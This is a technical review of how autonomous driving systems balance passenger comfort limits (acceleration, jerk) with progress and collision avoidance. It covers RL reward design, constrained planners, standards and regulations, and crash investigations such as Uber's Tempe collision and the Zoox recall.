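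On 76 routes in the CARLA simulator, PlanRL achieved a driving score of 80, compared with 75 for Roach, the earlier policy it builds on. Lim and colleagues did not report acceleration or jerk, so it is unknown whether PlanRL's ride was also more comfortable.

### A mode the passenger selects

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* lets passengers ask for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop. Each second, the policy changes the car's speed by a whole number of m/s between −3 and 3. The fast and comfortable modes have different rewards.

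| Term | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Short time to collision | weight 2 | weight 2 |
| Human-like time gap to the car ahead | weight 3 | weight 1.5 |
| Speed as a share of the speed limit | weight 3 | weight 1.5 |
| Jerk | none | −jerk² |

Both modes also deduct 10 points for breaking traffic rules and 50 for a collision, and add 2 for stopping correctly. The developers set these three values by trial and error.

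The largest possible jerk is 6 m/s³, when the car goes from speeding up at 3 m/s² to braking at 3 m/s². The penalty for this is 36 points, so avoiding a collision is always worth the discomfort. But a jerk of 4 m/s³ loses 16 points, more than the 10 for running a red light. A policy that has to brake suddenly for a light could therefore lose fewer points in that second by driving through it. Braking early avoids this conflict, and the developers encourage it by placing an imaginary stationary car at the stop line.

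In 25 simulated runs, jerk in comfort mode averaged 0.205 m/s³. The car drove only slightly slower than in fast mode (4.4 against 4.5 m/s) and left about twice the time gap to the car ahead. The developers do not report the jerk in fast mode, so one cannot tell how much the penalty reduced it. The average also does not show the peaks, since a jerk of 1 m/s³ in one second out of five, with none in the other four, would give about the same value. Because the policy acts only once per second, the average also does not show how abruptly a real car would start to brake.

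### Choosing weights and thresholds

Researchers often choose a jerk weight by trial and error, which can be risky. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes three motorway merges. With no jerk penalty, the acceleration was very uneven. A weight of 0.00075 made it much smoother. At 0.015, the car collided, probably because the penalty kept it from slowing down enough. These are single episodes, but they show that the useful range of weights can be narrow, and where it lies depends on the scale of the other rewards.

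Thresholds can vary just as much. *CaRL* (2025), which rewards progress along the route, uses nuPlan's comfort limits when training for that benchmark, but for CARLA it accepts braking of up to 20 m/s² and jerk of up to 30 m/s³. That braking threshold is about twice what tyres can achieve on dry asphalt, so it would allow any stop a real car could make.

### Imitation first, rewards afterwards

Developers now often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from Waymo, was an early large-scale example. Its policy learned from more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, using simple rewards as well as imitation. It failed over 38 per cent less often in the most difficult scenarios than a policy trained by imitation alone. The reported improvements were in safety and reliability. The rewards helped less in easy scenarios because the recordings covered those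 well.

Many recent systems first imitate human driving and then train on a benchmark score. *FocusDrive* (2026) and *RAF-VLA* (2026) both use the NAVSIM score, which includes comfort, with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy proposes several trajectories for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely:

advantage = (score of the trajectory − group average) / group standard deviation.

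Comfort is pass or fail in this score. If every trajectory in the group passes, comfort adds the same amount to each score and to the average, so it cancels out. Imitation-trained planners already pass in nearly every scene, so the comfort term will seldom affect training. Suppose one trajectory brakes at 1 m/s² and makes 90 per cent of the possible progress, while another brakes at 4 m/s² and makes 92 per cent. Both pass, but the harsher one scores 0.8 points more out of 100, so training favours it.

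Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the smoothness that a policy learned from human drivers. The small rise in jerk when Plan-R1 moved from imitation to reinforcement learning is consistent with this. *RAF-VLA* penalizes departures from the imitation-trained policy, which helps preserve the drivers' smoothness but also their other habits. The penalty sets no maximum for jerk.

*CARE-Drive* (2026) makes failing the comfort test much more expensive. In a second stage of training, it adds a bonus of

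progress × (2 − progress)

for trajectories that pass the collision, road, time-to-collision and comfort tests. At 90 per cent progress, a trajectory that passes everything gets 0.96 from the ordinary score and 0.99 from the bonus. One that fails only the comfort test gets 0.79 and no bonus. The failure now costs 1.16 instead of 0.17, about seven times as much. But the bonus also gives trajectories that pass a stronger incentive to make progress, so it may push them closer to the comfort thresholds.

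A reward that varies with jerk avoids the cancellation. *Drive As You Like* (2025) trains a separate output layer for each driving style, using rewards based on a trajectory's average speed, acceleration and jerk. Such a reward can distinguish two trajectories that both pass nuPlan's test. But averaging makes it less sensitive to brief jolts. A half-second jolt of 8 m/s³ raises the average jerk over an eight-second trajectory by only 0.5 m/s³.

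Imitation can also come after reinforcement learning. Rowe and colleagues first train a simple teacher policy by self-play, with comfort among its rewards. A larger camera-based policy then drives in simulation, and the teacher demonstrates what to do from each state the larger policy reaches. The larger policy never receives the comfort reward, so any smoothness it learns comes from copying the teacher. In a photorealistic simulator, it scored 38.5 overall, against 35.7 for the same design trained on human trajectories. We can't tell from these overall scores which policy gave the smoother ride.

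Human demonstrations may still be useful for behaviour that a reward fails to describe. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work among copies of a policy but not with people. They consider it fragile and laborious to fix this with detailed reward design, so they add a small amount of human data instead.

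### What is known about deployed systems

Companies describe their training in general terms. Waymo's published accounts mention human driving data, the miles its own vehicles have driven autonomously, and the Critic, which grades braking comfort. Waymo researchers combined imitation with rewards in the 2022 study, but the study doesn't show that the company's robotaxis are trained the same way. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents self-play as a way to prepare the company's automated trucks for rare and dangerous interactions.

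Tesla and Wayve train networks end to end on large amounts of recorded driving, so some of the smoothness of their cars presumably comes from copying people. Either company could also select its gentlest drivers to learn from, add comfort rewards or smooth the planned path afterwards.

These outlines don't give enough detail to calculate how much discomfort a deployed car would trade for a second saved, whereas anyone can calculate this for Gigaflow from its published reward. Passengers can measure the jerk of a robotaxi ride with a motion sensor, but they can't tell from the measurement whether the smoothness came from human examples, a reward or a filter.

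## Enforcing limits as hard rules

When a limit is enforced only by a penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective will outweigh the penalty. To prevent this, engineers can add the limit to the planner's optimisation problem as a constraint, correct a policy's commands before the car carries them out, or let the policy choose only among allowed commands.

### Bounds in a model predictive controller

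A model predictive controller plans by solving an optimisation problem for the next stretch of road. It carries out the start of the best plan, measures the car's new state and solves the problem again. The planner that Theiner and colleagues tuned with passenger comparisons works this way. At each step it chooses a longitudinal acceleration and a path curvature. Leaving out an optional cost for the plan's final state, the problem is to minimise

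Σ step duration × (1 + w₁ × speeding up² + w₂ × braking² + w₃ × lateral acceleration² + w₄ × longitudinal jerk² + w₅ × lateral jerk²)

subject to these conditions at every step:

- the next state follows from the current state and the command, according to the vehicle model;
- (longitudinal acceleration / its maximum)² + (lateral acceleration / its maximum)² ≤ 1;
- speed is above zero and no higher than a set maximum;
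- the car stays between the edges of the road;
- acceleration and curvature stay within the vehicle's physical range.

The solver may return only a plan that meets every condition, so it cannot violate one to save time. The weights w₁ to w₅ affect only which of the allowed plans it chooses.

In this planner, comfort is entirely a matter of the weights. Theiner and colleagues chose the two acceleration maxima conservatively, to stay within the tyres' grip and within the range where their simple vehicle model is accurate. A passenger's answers can make the ride gentler or brisker, but they can't take it past those maxima. To enforce comfort as well, engineers would replace the maxima with comfortable values and add a condition for jerk:

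|next acceleration − current acceleration| ≤ jerk limit × step duration.

A jerk limit of 2 m/s³ would let acceleration change by at most 0.2 m/s² in each 0.1-second step.

### The g-g diagram as a constraint

The second condition in the list keeps acceleration inside an ellipse on a g-g diagram, the chart of longitudinal against lateral acceleration that Kalabic and colleagues adjusted with yes and no buttons. The planner therefore has to brake before a bend or brake more gently as the bend tightens.

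A US patent, *Control of autonomous vehicles adaptive to user driving preferences* (2023), describes a controller that enforces such a boundary and adjusts it when a passenger complains. Passengers rarely give the cause of a complaint, so the system searches the driving log for the acceleration closest to its limit just before the complaint, and lowers that limit. If none was close, it changes the exponent p, which sets how much braking and cornering the car may combine. The patent associates values of p below about 1 with unskilled drivers, who have trouble combining the two, and values between 1 and 2 with skilled drivers.

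Low exponents make the optimisation harder. With both limits at 3 m/s² and an exponent of 0.6, the car is allowed to brake at 3 m/s² or corner at 3 m/s², but not to do both at 1.5 m/s² at the same time. The average of two allowed commands can therefore be forbidden. A solver that improves its plan in small steps may settle on braking first and turning later and miss a better plan on the other side of the forbidden region.

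A g-g diagram also does not limit jerk. A car that switches from speeding up at 2 m/s² to braking at 2 m/s² in a tenth of a second stays inside a 2 m/s² boundary, but its jerk is 40 m/s³ during the switch.

### When no plan is allowed

Hard constraints can leave the solver with no solution at all. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a bend with a radius of 50 metres comes within its planning range, 40 metres ahead. With a lateral limit of 3 m/s², it must enter the bend at no more than 12.2 m/s. Slowing down in time takes a deceleration of

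(20² − 12.2²) / (2 × 40) ≈ 3.1 m/s².

If the braking limit is 2 m/s², every plan breaks one limit or the other, so the problem is infeasible and the solver returns an error instead of a trajectory.

The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity s that the solver may raise above zero at a price:

braking ≤ 2 + s, with s ≥ 0 and a penalty on s in the cost.

The solver can now set s to 1.1 and have the car brake at 3.1 m/s². If the lateral limit has a slack variable too, the car could instead brake at 2 m/s² and take the bend at 4.8 m/s². The penalties determine which option the solver selects. In this example, each extra 1 m/s² of braking reduces lateral acceleration by 1.6 m/s², so with equal penalties per m/s² the solver puts all of the excess into braking.

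Slack makes the rule soft again, but how soft depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose each 1 m/s² of excess braking lowers the rest of the cost by g. With a penalty of ρ × s², the best choice is

s = g / (2ρ),

which is never quite zero, so the car slightly exceeds the limit whenever doing so helps at all. With a penalty of ρ × s, the best choice is zero as long as ρ is larger than g. A large enough linear penalty therefore acts as a hard rule wherever an allowed plan exists and gives way only where none does. Engineers still need an upper bound on g, which is difficult if the same cost function contains a large penalty for collisions. They can avoid that difficulty by making collision avoidance a constraint without slack.

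Engineers can also avoid infeasibility in some cases. The general form of the problem in Theiner and colleagues' paper allows separate conditions on the last point of a plan. One such condition could require that the car can always stop comfortably within the road it has already planned for. With braking at 2 m/s² and a planning range of 40 metres, this would cap speed at 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). The car would then have enough room to slow down for the bend, but it would be limited to 46 km/h on any road where it could plan only 40 metres ahead. The condition also would not protect a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead.

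### Correcting a policy's commands

A trained policy produces a command without solving any such problem, so the limit has to come from a separate step. Projection replaces a forbidden command with the closest allowed one:

corrected command = the allowed command that minimises |command − allowed command|².

If each quantity has its own fixed limit, projection reduces any value that exceeds its limit to that limit, which is known as clipping. With a combined limit, projection changes several quantities at once, and the closest permitted command isn't always the safest. For example, a car is travelling through a bend at 15 m/s, and the policy commands 2 m/s² of braking and 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Under a combined limit of 2 m/s², projection reduces both to 1.4 m/s². The bend has a radius of 112 metres, which requires the full 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so the car follows a radius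 of 159 metres instead and drifts towards the outside. A correction that prioritised steering would drop the braking and keep the car in its lane.

Projection also causes a mismatch if engineers add it only after training, because the policy learned how late it could brake when it was allowed to brake harder. Training with projection in place solves this, but many different commands may then have the same effect, and the policy can no longer learn to choose between them.

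### Why a fixed grid of commands collapses

This loss of choice is worst for steering at high speed. From the bicycle model, the largest steering angle that respects a lateral limit is

arctan(wheelbase × lateral limit / speed²).

Suppose a policy for a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres chooses among 13 steering angles, from −30° to 30° in steps of 5°. The table shows the choices that remain under a lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s².

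| Speed (m/s) | Largest allowed angle | Grid angles within the limit | Different angles left after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6° | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 4.8° | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.2° | 1 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.5° | 1 | 3 |

From 10 m/s upward, the policy can only steer straight ahead or as far left or right as the limit allows. To follow a gentle motorway bend that needs 0.2° of steering, it would have to alternate between 0° and 0.5°. At 30 m/s, each switch changes lateral acceleration by 3 m/s², which no reasonable jerk limit would permit.

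A finer grid is a poor solution. Thirteen angles spread evenly over the range allowed at 30 m/s would be 0.09° apart, and covering the full 60° at that spacing would take about 670 angles. Nearly all of them would fall outside the allowed range at high speed, and at parking speed neighbouring angles would be almost indistinguishable.

Commanding the steering rate instead of the angle doesn't remove the problem. Under a lateral jerk limit of 2 m/s³, the front wheels can turn at no more than about 3.2° per second at 10 m/s and 0.36° per second at 30 m/s, so a fixed grid of steering rates also leaves few allowed choices at high speed.

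### Recomputing the grid at every step

Rothenhäusler and colleagues addressed this by fitting the grid to the allowed commands ten times a second. Their policies choose among 91 commands, which combine 7 accelerations with 13 steering rates. Fitting the grid is difficult because lateral acceleration, which equals the car's next speed times its yaw rate, depends on both choices. But the yaw rate in their model depends only on the current speed and the steering command. Once the steering command is fixed, lateral acceleration is proportional to the next speed, so dividing the lateral acceleration limit by the yaw rate gives the allowed speeds.

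The simulator does the following at each step:

1. It combines the acceleration and jerk limits into a range for the next longitudinal acceleration and a range for the next lateral acceleration.
2. It picks 17 steering rates around the previous one, from a range that the lateral limit roughly allows at the current speed.
3. For each steering rate, it calculates exactly which longitudinal accelerations satisfy both ranges.
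4. It finds a large rectangle of allowed combinations, which includes the previous command if that is still allowed.
5. It assigns the 91 commands to points in the rectangle.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², no longitudinal acceleration, and a jerk limit of 2 m/s³ in each direction. A tenth of a second later, its lateral acceleration must be between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s² and its longitudinal acceleration between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s². If the steering produces a yaw rate of 0.05 rad/s, every longitudinal acceleration in that range is allowed. At 0.06 rad/s, lateral acceleration is 1.2 m/s² at 20 m/s, so the car may slow down but not speed up. At 0.061 rad/s, the car would have to slow to 19.7 m/s within that tenth of a second. The jerk limit doesn't allow such hard braking, so the steering command is forbidden.

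The rectangle leaves out some allowed commands. If it includes the yaw rate of 0.06 rad/s, it has to exclude speeding up at every other yaw rate too. In return, the policy can choose acceleration and steering independently, because every combination inside the rectangle is allowed.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared two ways of assigning commands to the rectangle. In the clipped version, each command has a fixed physical value, and the simulator moves any command that falls outside the rectangle to the nearest edge. In the adaptive version, the outermost commands are always the edges of the rectangle, the middle one repeats the previous command where possible, and the others are spread evenly on either side. All 91 commands then differ, but each command's physical value changes with speed. Both kinds of policy receive the edges of the rectangle and the previous command as inputs.

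This method avoids the problem of the infeasible bend because its constraints do not cover collisions or road edges. The policy always has an allowed command, but possibly none that will keep the car on the road.

### Near-zero violations and more collisions

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained the policy on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on another 10,000. The policy controlled every vehicle in a scene for 9.1 seconds. The simulator removed a vehicle when it reached its goal, collided or left the road, and training used simple rewards for these outcomes. They repeated the training three times for each set of commands.

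They used two profiles based on Bae and colleagues' compilation. The aggressive profile represents the extremes of human driving. The normal profile is for seated occupants and is looser than the limits for public transport, unlike the road-test profile that Bae and colleagues also called normal. The table gives the share of vehicles with each outcome.

| Commands | Profile | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
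|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and steering rate | none | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Jerk | none | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk, fixed grid | aggressive | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Clipped | aggressive | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Adaptive | aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Jerk, fixed grid | normal | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
| Clipped | normal | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Adaptive | normal | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

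Without enforced limits, the policies that chose acceleration and steering exceeded even the aggressive profile's limits on well over a quarter of their steps, most often in lateral jerk. The worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. The clipped and adaptive versions reduced violations to almost zero. The few that remained occurred in situations such as when the wheels could not physically turn far enough to stay within the limits, and the largest exceeded a jerk limit by 0.26 per cent.

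Enforcing the envelope with the aggressive profile lowers goal completion by about two percentage points, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude is a small loss, but most of that loss comes from crashes. Of the 1.85 points lost with the adaptive version, 1.17 are additional collisions, 0.46 are additional vehicles leaving the road, and only about 0.2 are vehicles that ran out of time. Among 10,000 vehicles, 48 collided without limits, 165 with the aggressive profile and 227 with the normal one. More than tripling the number of collisions is a serious drawback for a feature meant to make passengers more comfortable.

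Their best defence is that the figure of 48 is unrealistic, because the unlimited policies avoided collisions with last-moment manoeuvres that no actual car could perform, such as going from full throttle to full braking within a tenth of a second. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore treat the low collision rate as a measure of how permissive the simulator is. This is a fair objection to using 0.48 per cent as the baseline, but it doesn't show that the whole increase is an artefact. A car on dry asphalt can brake almost twice as hard as anyone did in the human tests that Bae and colleagues cite, so a profile based on the extremes of human driving still forbids stops that a real car could make.

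The experiments lack a comparison with a policy limited only by what tyres, brakes and steering can physically do. That comparison would show how many extra collisions the comfort limits cause. The simulated collision rates also cannot be treated as real-world rates, since about one vehicle in 200 crashed within nine seconds even under the unlimited policy.

The jerk limits may account for much of the increase, though Rothenhäusler and colleagues did not test them separately from the acceleration limits. If a car travelling at 15 m/s can brake at 5 m/s² at once, it stops in 22.5 metres. With a jerk limit of 2 m/s³, it takes 2.5 seconds to reach full braking and stops in about 40 metres. The results for the two policies that choose jerk directly also suggest this, since both kept acceleration within bounds and limiting jerk as well raised collisions from 1.16 to 1.79 per cent. The Delft experiment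 gives little support for a low jerk limit for seated passengers, so relaxing it might recover some safety without much loss of comfort.

The advantage of the adaptive grid over clipping is also smaller than the geometry suggests. With the aggressive profile, collision rates were nearly the same. With the normal profile, the adaptive grid led to more collisions than clipping, although the policy reached slightly more goals and left the road less often. A policy that acts ten times a second can probably manage most ordinary driving with a small set of steering commands, because each one changes the car's motion only slightly. The difference was clearer in a slalom that Rothenhäusler and colleagues built by hand from parked cars, where the adaptive policy reached its goals within the limits.

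Driving within the limits could still be rough. With the aggressive profile, the adaptive policy's longitudinal acceleration fell outside the normal profile on about 74 per cent of steps. Rothenhäusler and colleagues present this as evidence that the limits do not make policies overly cautious, but a passenger would feel constant hard braking and accelerating. They suggest adding a comfort reward within the allowed range, which would reward the policy for staying away from the limits.

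The guarantee also applies to one point of a simulated car, the middle of the rear axle. A passenger sitting further forward feels an additional

distance ahead of the axle × yaw acceleration.

At 5 m/s, a lateral jerk of 2 m/s³ at the axle means a yaw acceleration of 0.4 rad/s², which adds 0.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration for a passenger sitting 1.5 metres ahead of the axle. If the jerk then switches from 2 to −2 m/s³ in a tenth of a second, the jerk at the axle stays within the limit, but that passenger feels about 12 m/s³. Engineers could apply the limits at the seats instead. In a real car, they would also need a margin for the delay between command and motion.

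### Limits in standards and law

Standards bodies and governments have also set numerical limits, mostly for systems that assist a driver. The table lists the main limits and their sources.

| Rule | Limit | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 15622:2010, speeding up | 2.0 m/s² | none given |
| ISO 15622:2010, braking | 3.5 m/s², averaged over 2 s | none given |
| ISO 15622:2010, increase in braking | 2.5 m/s³, averaged over 1 s | none given |
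| ISO 22179:2009, low speed | 4 m/s² speeding up, 5 m/s² braking, 5 m/s³ jerk | none given |
| Both ISO standards, following a car through bends | 2.0 or 2.3 m/s² lateral | behaviour of 95% of drivers |
| UN Regulation 79, lane keeping in passenger cars | 3 m/s² lateral, 5 m/s³ averaged over 0.5 s | none given |
| UN Regulation 157, stopping when the driver does not take over | 4 m/s² | none given |

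Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead. ISO 15622 (ISO, 2010) covers its use in freely flowing motorway traffic. According to a footnote, the minimum speed for automatic acceleration, 5 m/s, matches the lowest limit of existing cruise controls, but the braking and jerk limits have no such footnote.

Because these limits apply to averages, they allow braking that is briefly harsher than the limit values. A car could jump instantly to a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², hold it for one second, then jump to 5 m/s² for the next 0.9 seconds and still comply. Its average deceleration over two seconds would be exactly 3.5 m/s², and its deceleration would never rise by more than 2.5 m/s² within one second.

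ISO 22179 covered cruise control that also works in stop-and-go traffic. De Winkel and colleagues found no empirical grounds for its limits, which they quote as looser at 20 m/s and stricter at 5 m/s. They probably have the speeds reversed, because the stricter limits are identical to the motorway limits in ISO 15622. If so, the standard permits harder braking in slow traffic, where gaps are short.

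It also contains a minimum. According to ISO (2009), the system must be able to stop behind a car that slows from 10 m/s at 2.5 m/s², and must offer a following gap of between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds at that speed. At 2.2 seconds, the following car has 22 metres plus the 20 metres in which the car ahead stops. Even if it reacts instantly, it must brake at

10² / (2 × 42) ≈ 1.2 m/s².

The cautious and road-test profiles of Bae and colleagues allow accelerations of up to 0.9 and 0.6 m/s², respectively. A cruise control that enforced either value as a hard limit on braking would hit the car in front.

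Only the lateral values in the table have a published basis, and they are not comfort limits. They set the maximum speed at which the system must be able to follow the car ahead through a bend. On a bend with a radius of 125 metres, 2.3 m/s² gives 17 m/s (61 km/h). ISO (2018) merged the two standards into a new edition of ISO 15622 and removed the classes of bend that these values belonged to. ISO has sent a draft of the next edition to its members for comment.

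UN Regulation 79 covers steering systems, including those that keep a car in its lane. Its lateral limit of 3 m/s² is well above the 1.87 m/s² at which lateral pulses became "Terrible" in Delft, and its jerk limit allows lateral acceleration to jump by 2.5 m/s² at once. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane until the driver has to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop and should aim not to exceed 4 m/s². These limits keep an automated system from surprising its driver or the traffic behind, but they are too loose to ensure a comfortable ride.

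### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle rules. One is draft regulation 185, on vehicle approval. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

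The other is a global technical regulation, which each country has to adopt into its own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the draft covers the driving task, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, monitoring after deployment, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe.

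The drafters deliberately set few fixed thresholds. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). At that stage, provisions that were not final were still in square brackets.

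GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises an amendment that removed the brackets around a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². The threshold appears in a table on "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is what the car does when it can't continue its trip normally. UN Regulation 157 uses the same number, also for an unusual stop rather than everyday braking.

Under a safety-case approach, the manufacturer largely chooses the everyday comfort limit and then has to defend its effect on safety. A company that enforced the normal profile would have to explain results like the increase from 48 to 227 collisions. It would also have to justify a looser limit for a shuttle with standing passengers, since most of Hirshfeld's volunteers could not withstand 4 m/s² even while holding a pole.

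## Emergencies in which comfort and collision avoidance conflict

A car that must respect a comfort limit needs more road to stop. Suppose it is travelling at speed v, increases its deceleration at a constant jerk J until it reaches a, and holds a until it stops. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) + v × a / (2J) − a³ / (24J²).

The first term is the stopping distance if full braking starts instantly. The second is the extra distance travelled while the braking builds up, and the third is a small correction. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the stopping distance is 12.1 + 11.1 − 0.9 = 22.3 metres. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, it is 12.1 + 2.8 − 0.1 = 14.8 metres.

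| Deceleration limit (m/s²) | Jerk limit (m/s³) | Stopping distance (m) | Speed after 15 m (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 22 | 38 |
| 2 | none | 48 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 63 | 48 |

The last column shows how fast the car would hit a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, a car that may brake at 8 m/s² hits the pedestrian only 4 km/h slower than a car that may never exceed 2 m/s², because it reaches the pedestrian before the stronger braking can build up. The distances leave out the time the software needs to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake. Each tenth of a second adds 1.4 metres.

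### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. It could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not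 at a crosswalk. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains what the software did next. It defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. In an emergency it followed these steps:

1. Hold back any braking for one second, while the software checks the hazard and looks for another path, or the operator takes over. The operator gets no alert at this point.
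2. If the hazard remains and braking within the two limits can prevent the collision, brake as hard as the limits allow.
3. If braking within the limits cannot prevent the collision, sound an alert and slow down gradually.

Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. But the delay prevented braking when the car had the least room. At 50 km/h, a car with these limits needs 23 metres to stop. A pedestrian appearing 20 metres ahead therefore counts as an emergency, and the car travels 14 metres before the one-second delay ends. It can then no longer avoid the collision, so it only slows gradually. With the same deceleration limit of 7 m/s², but a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ and no delay, it would stop in about 16 metres.

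In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, the operator took the steering wheel, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect other rules would have had. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and already slowing at about 1 m/s² for a turn ahead.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact (km/h) |
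|---|---|
| What happened | 63 |
| Immediate braking within the original limits | 50 |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 35 |
| The same, with braking at 9 m/s² | 20 |

The last row uses roughly the deceleration that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Even then, the car would not have stopped in time, but it would have hit with about a tenth of the energy. The delay, the jerk limit and the deceleration limit each made the impact worse.

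The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

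Yet comfort and collision avoidance would not have conflicted if the software had predicted her path earlier. Braking at 2 m/s² from the moment of first detection would have stopped the car in 98 metres, 9 metres short of her.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the braking limits, as the probable cause. She failed to do so because she was visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing causes were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture. Two further factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB separately concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had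 made testing on public roads riskier. It accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, but not when hard braking is also withheld in unavoidable crashes.

After the crash, Uber phased out the delay, let the car brake hard even if this would only reduce the impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Neither NTSB report mentions a change to the deceleration limit of 7 m/s². Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking active and changed how its software tracks and predicts pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Braking at about 2.7 m/s² from that point would have been enough to stop the car in time.

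Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms on faster and more varied roads.

A more recent collision shows the value of braking when it is too late to stop. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a pedestrian who emerged from behind a stopped vehicle. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the pedestrian stood up and walked to the pavement. By Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy.

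### False alarms and the Zoox recall

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms, because sudden braking can also cause crashes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end crashes followed unnecessary braking.

The evidence is clearer for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which describes two collisions between its test cars and motorcycles in April 2024. In Las Vegas, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, just as a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car.

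In *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), part of its investigation of Zoox, NHTSA noted that neither the cyclist nor the motorcyclist had been ahead of the car when it began braking. It warned that people behind a car cannot reasonably anticipate such stops. It asked Zoox to count every time its software had braked at more than 0.4 g (3.92 m/s²), which is close to nuPlan's comfort threshold of 4.05 m/s².

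NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025. It had already updated the software by then, with the last updates in November 2024, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). Zoox told the agency that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the consequences minor. It also reported no recurrence after April 2024.

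### Injuries to test drivers

Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a crash. In 2026 TechCrunch obtained injury records from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and found about two dozen injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. It counted 16 at Waymo's driver contractor and up to 8 at Zoox, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (凤凰网, 2026). Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that most of the injuries followed hard braking or sudden changes of direction, and that they included sprains, back pain and whiplash.

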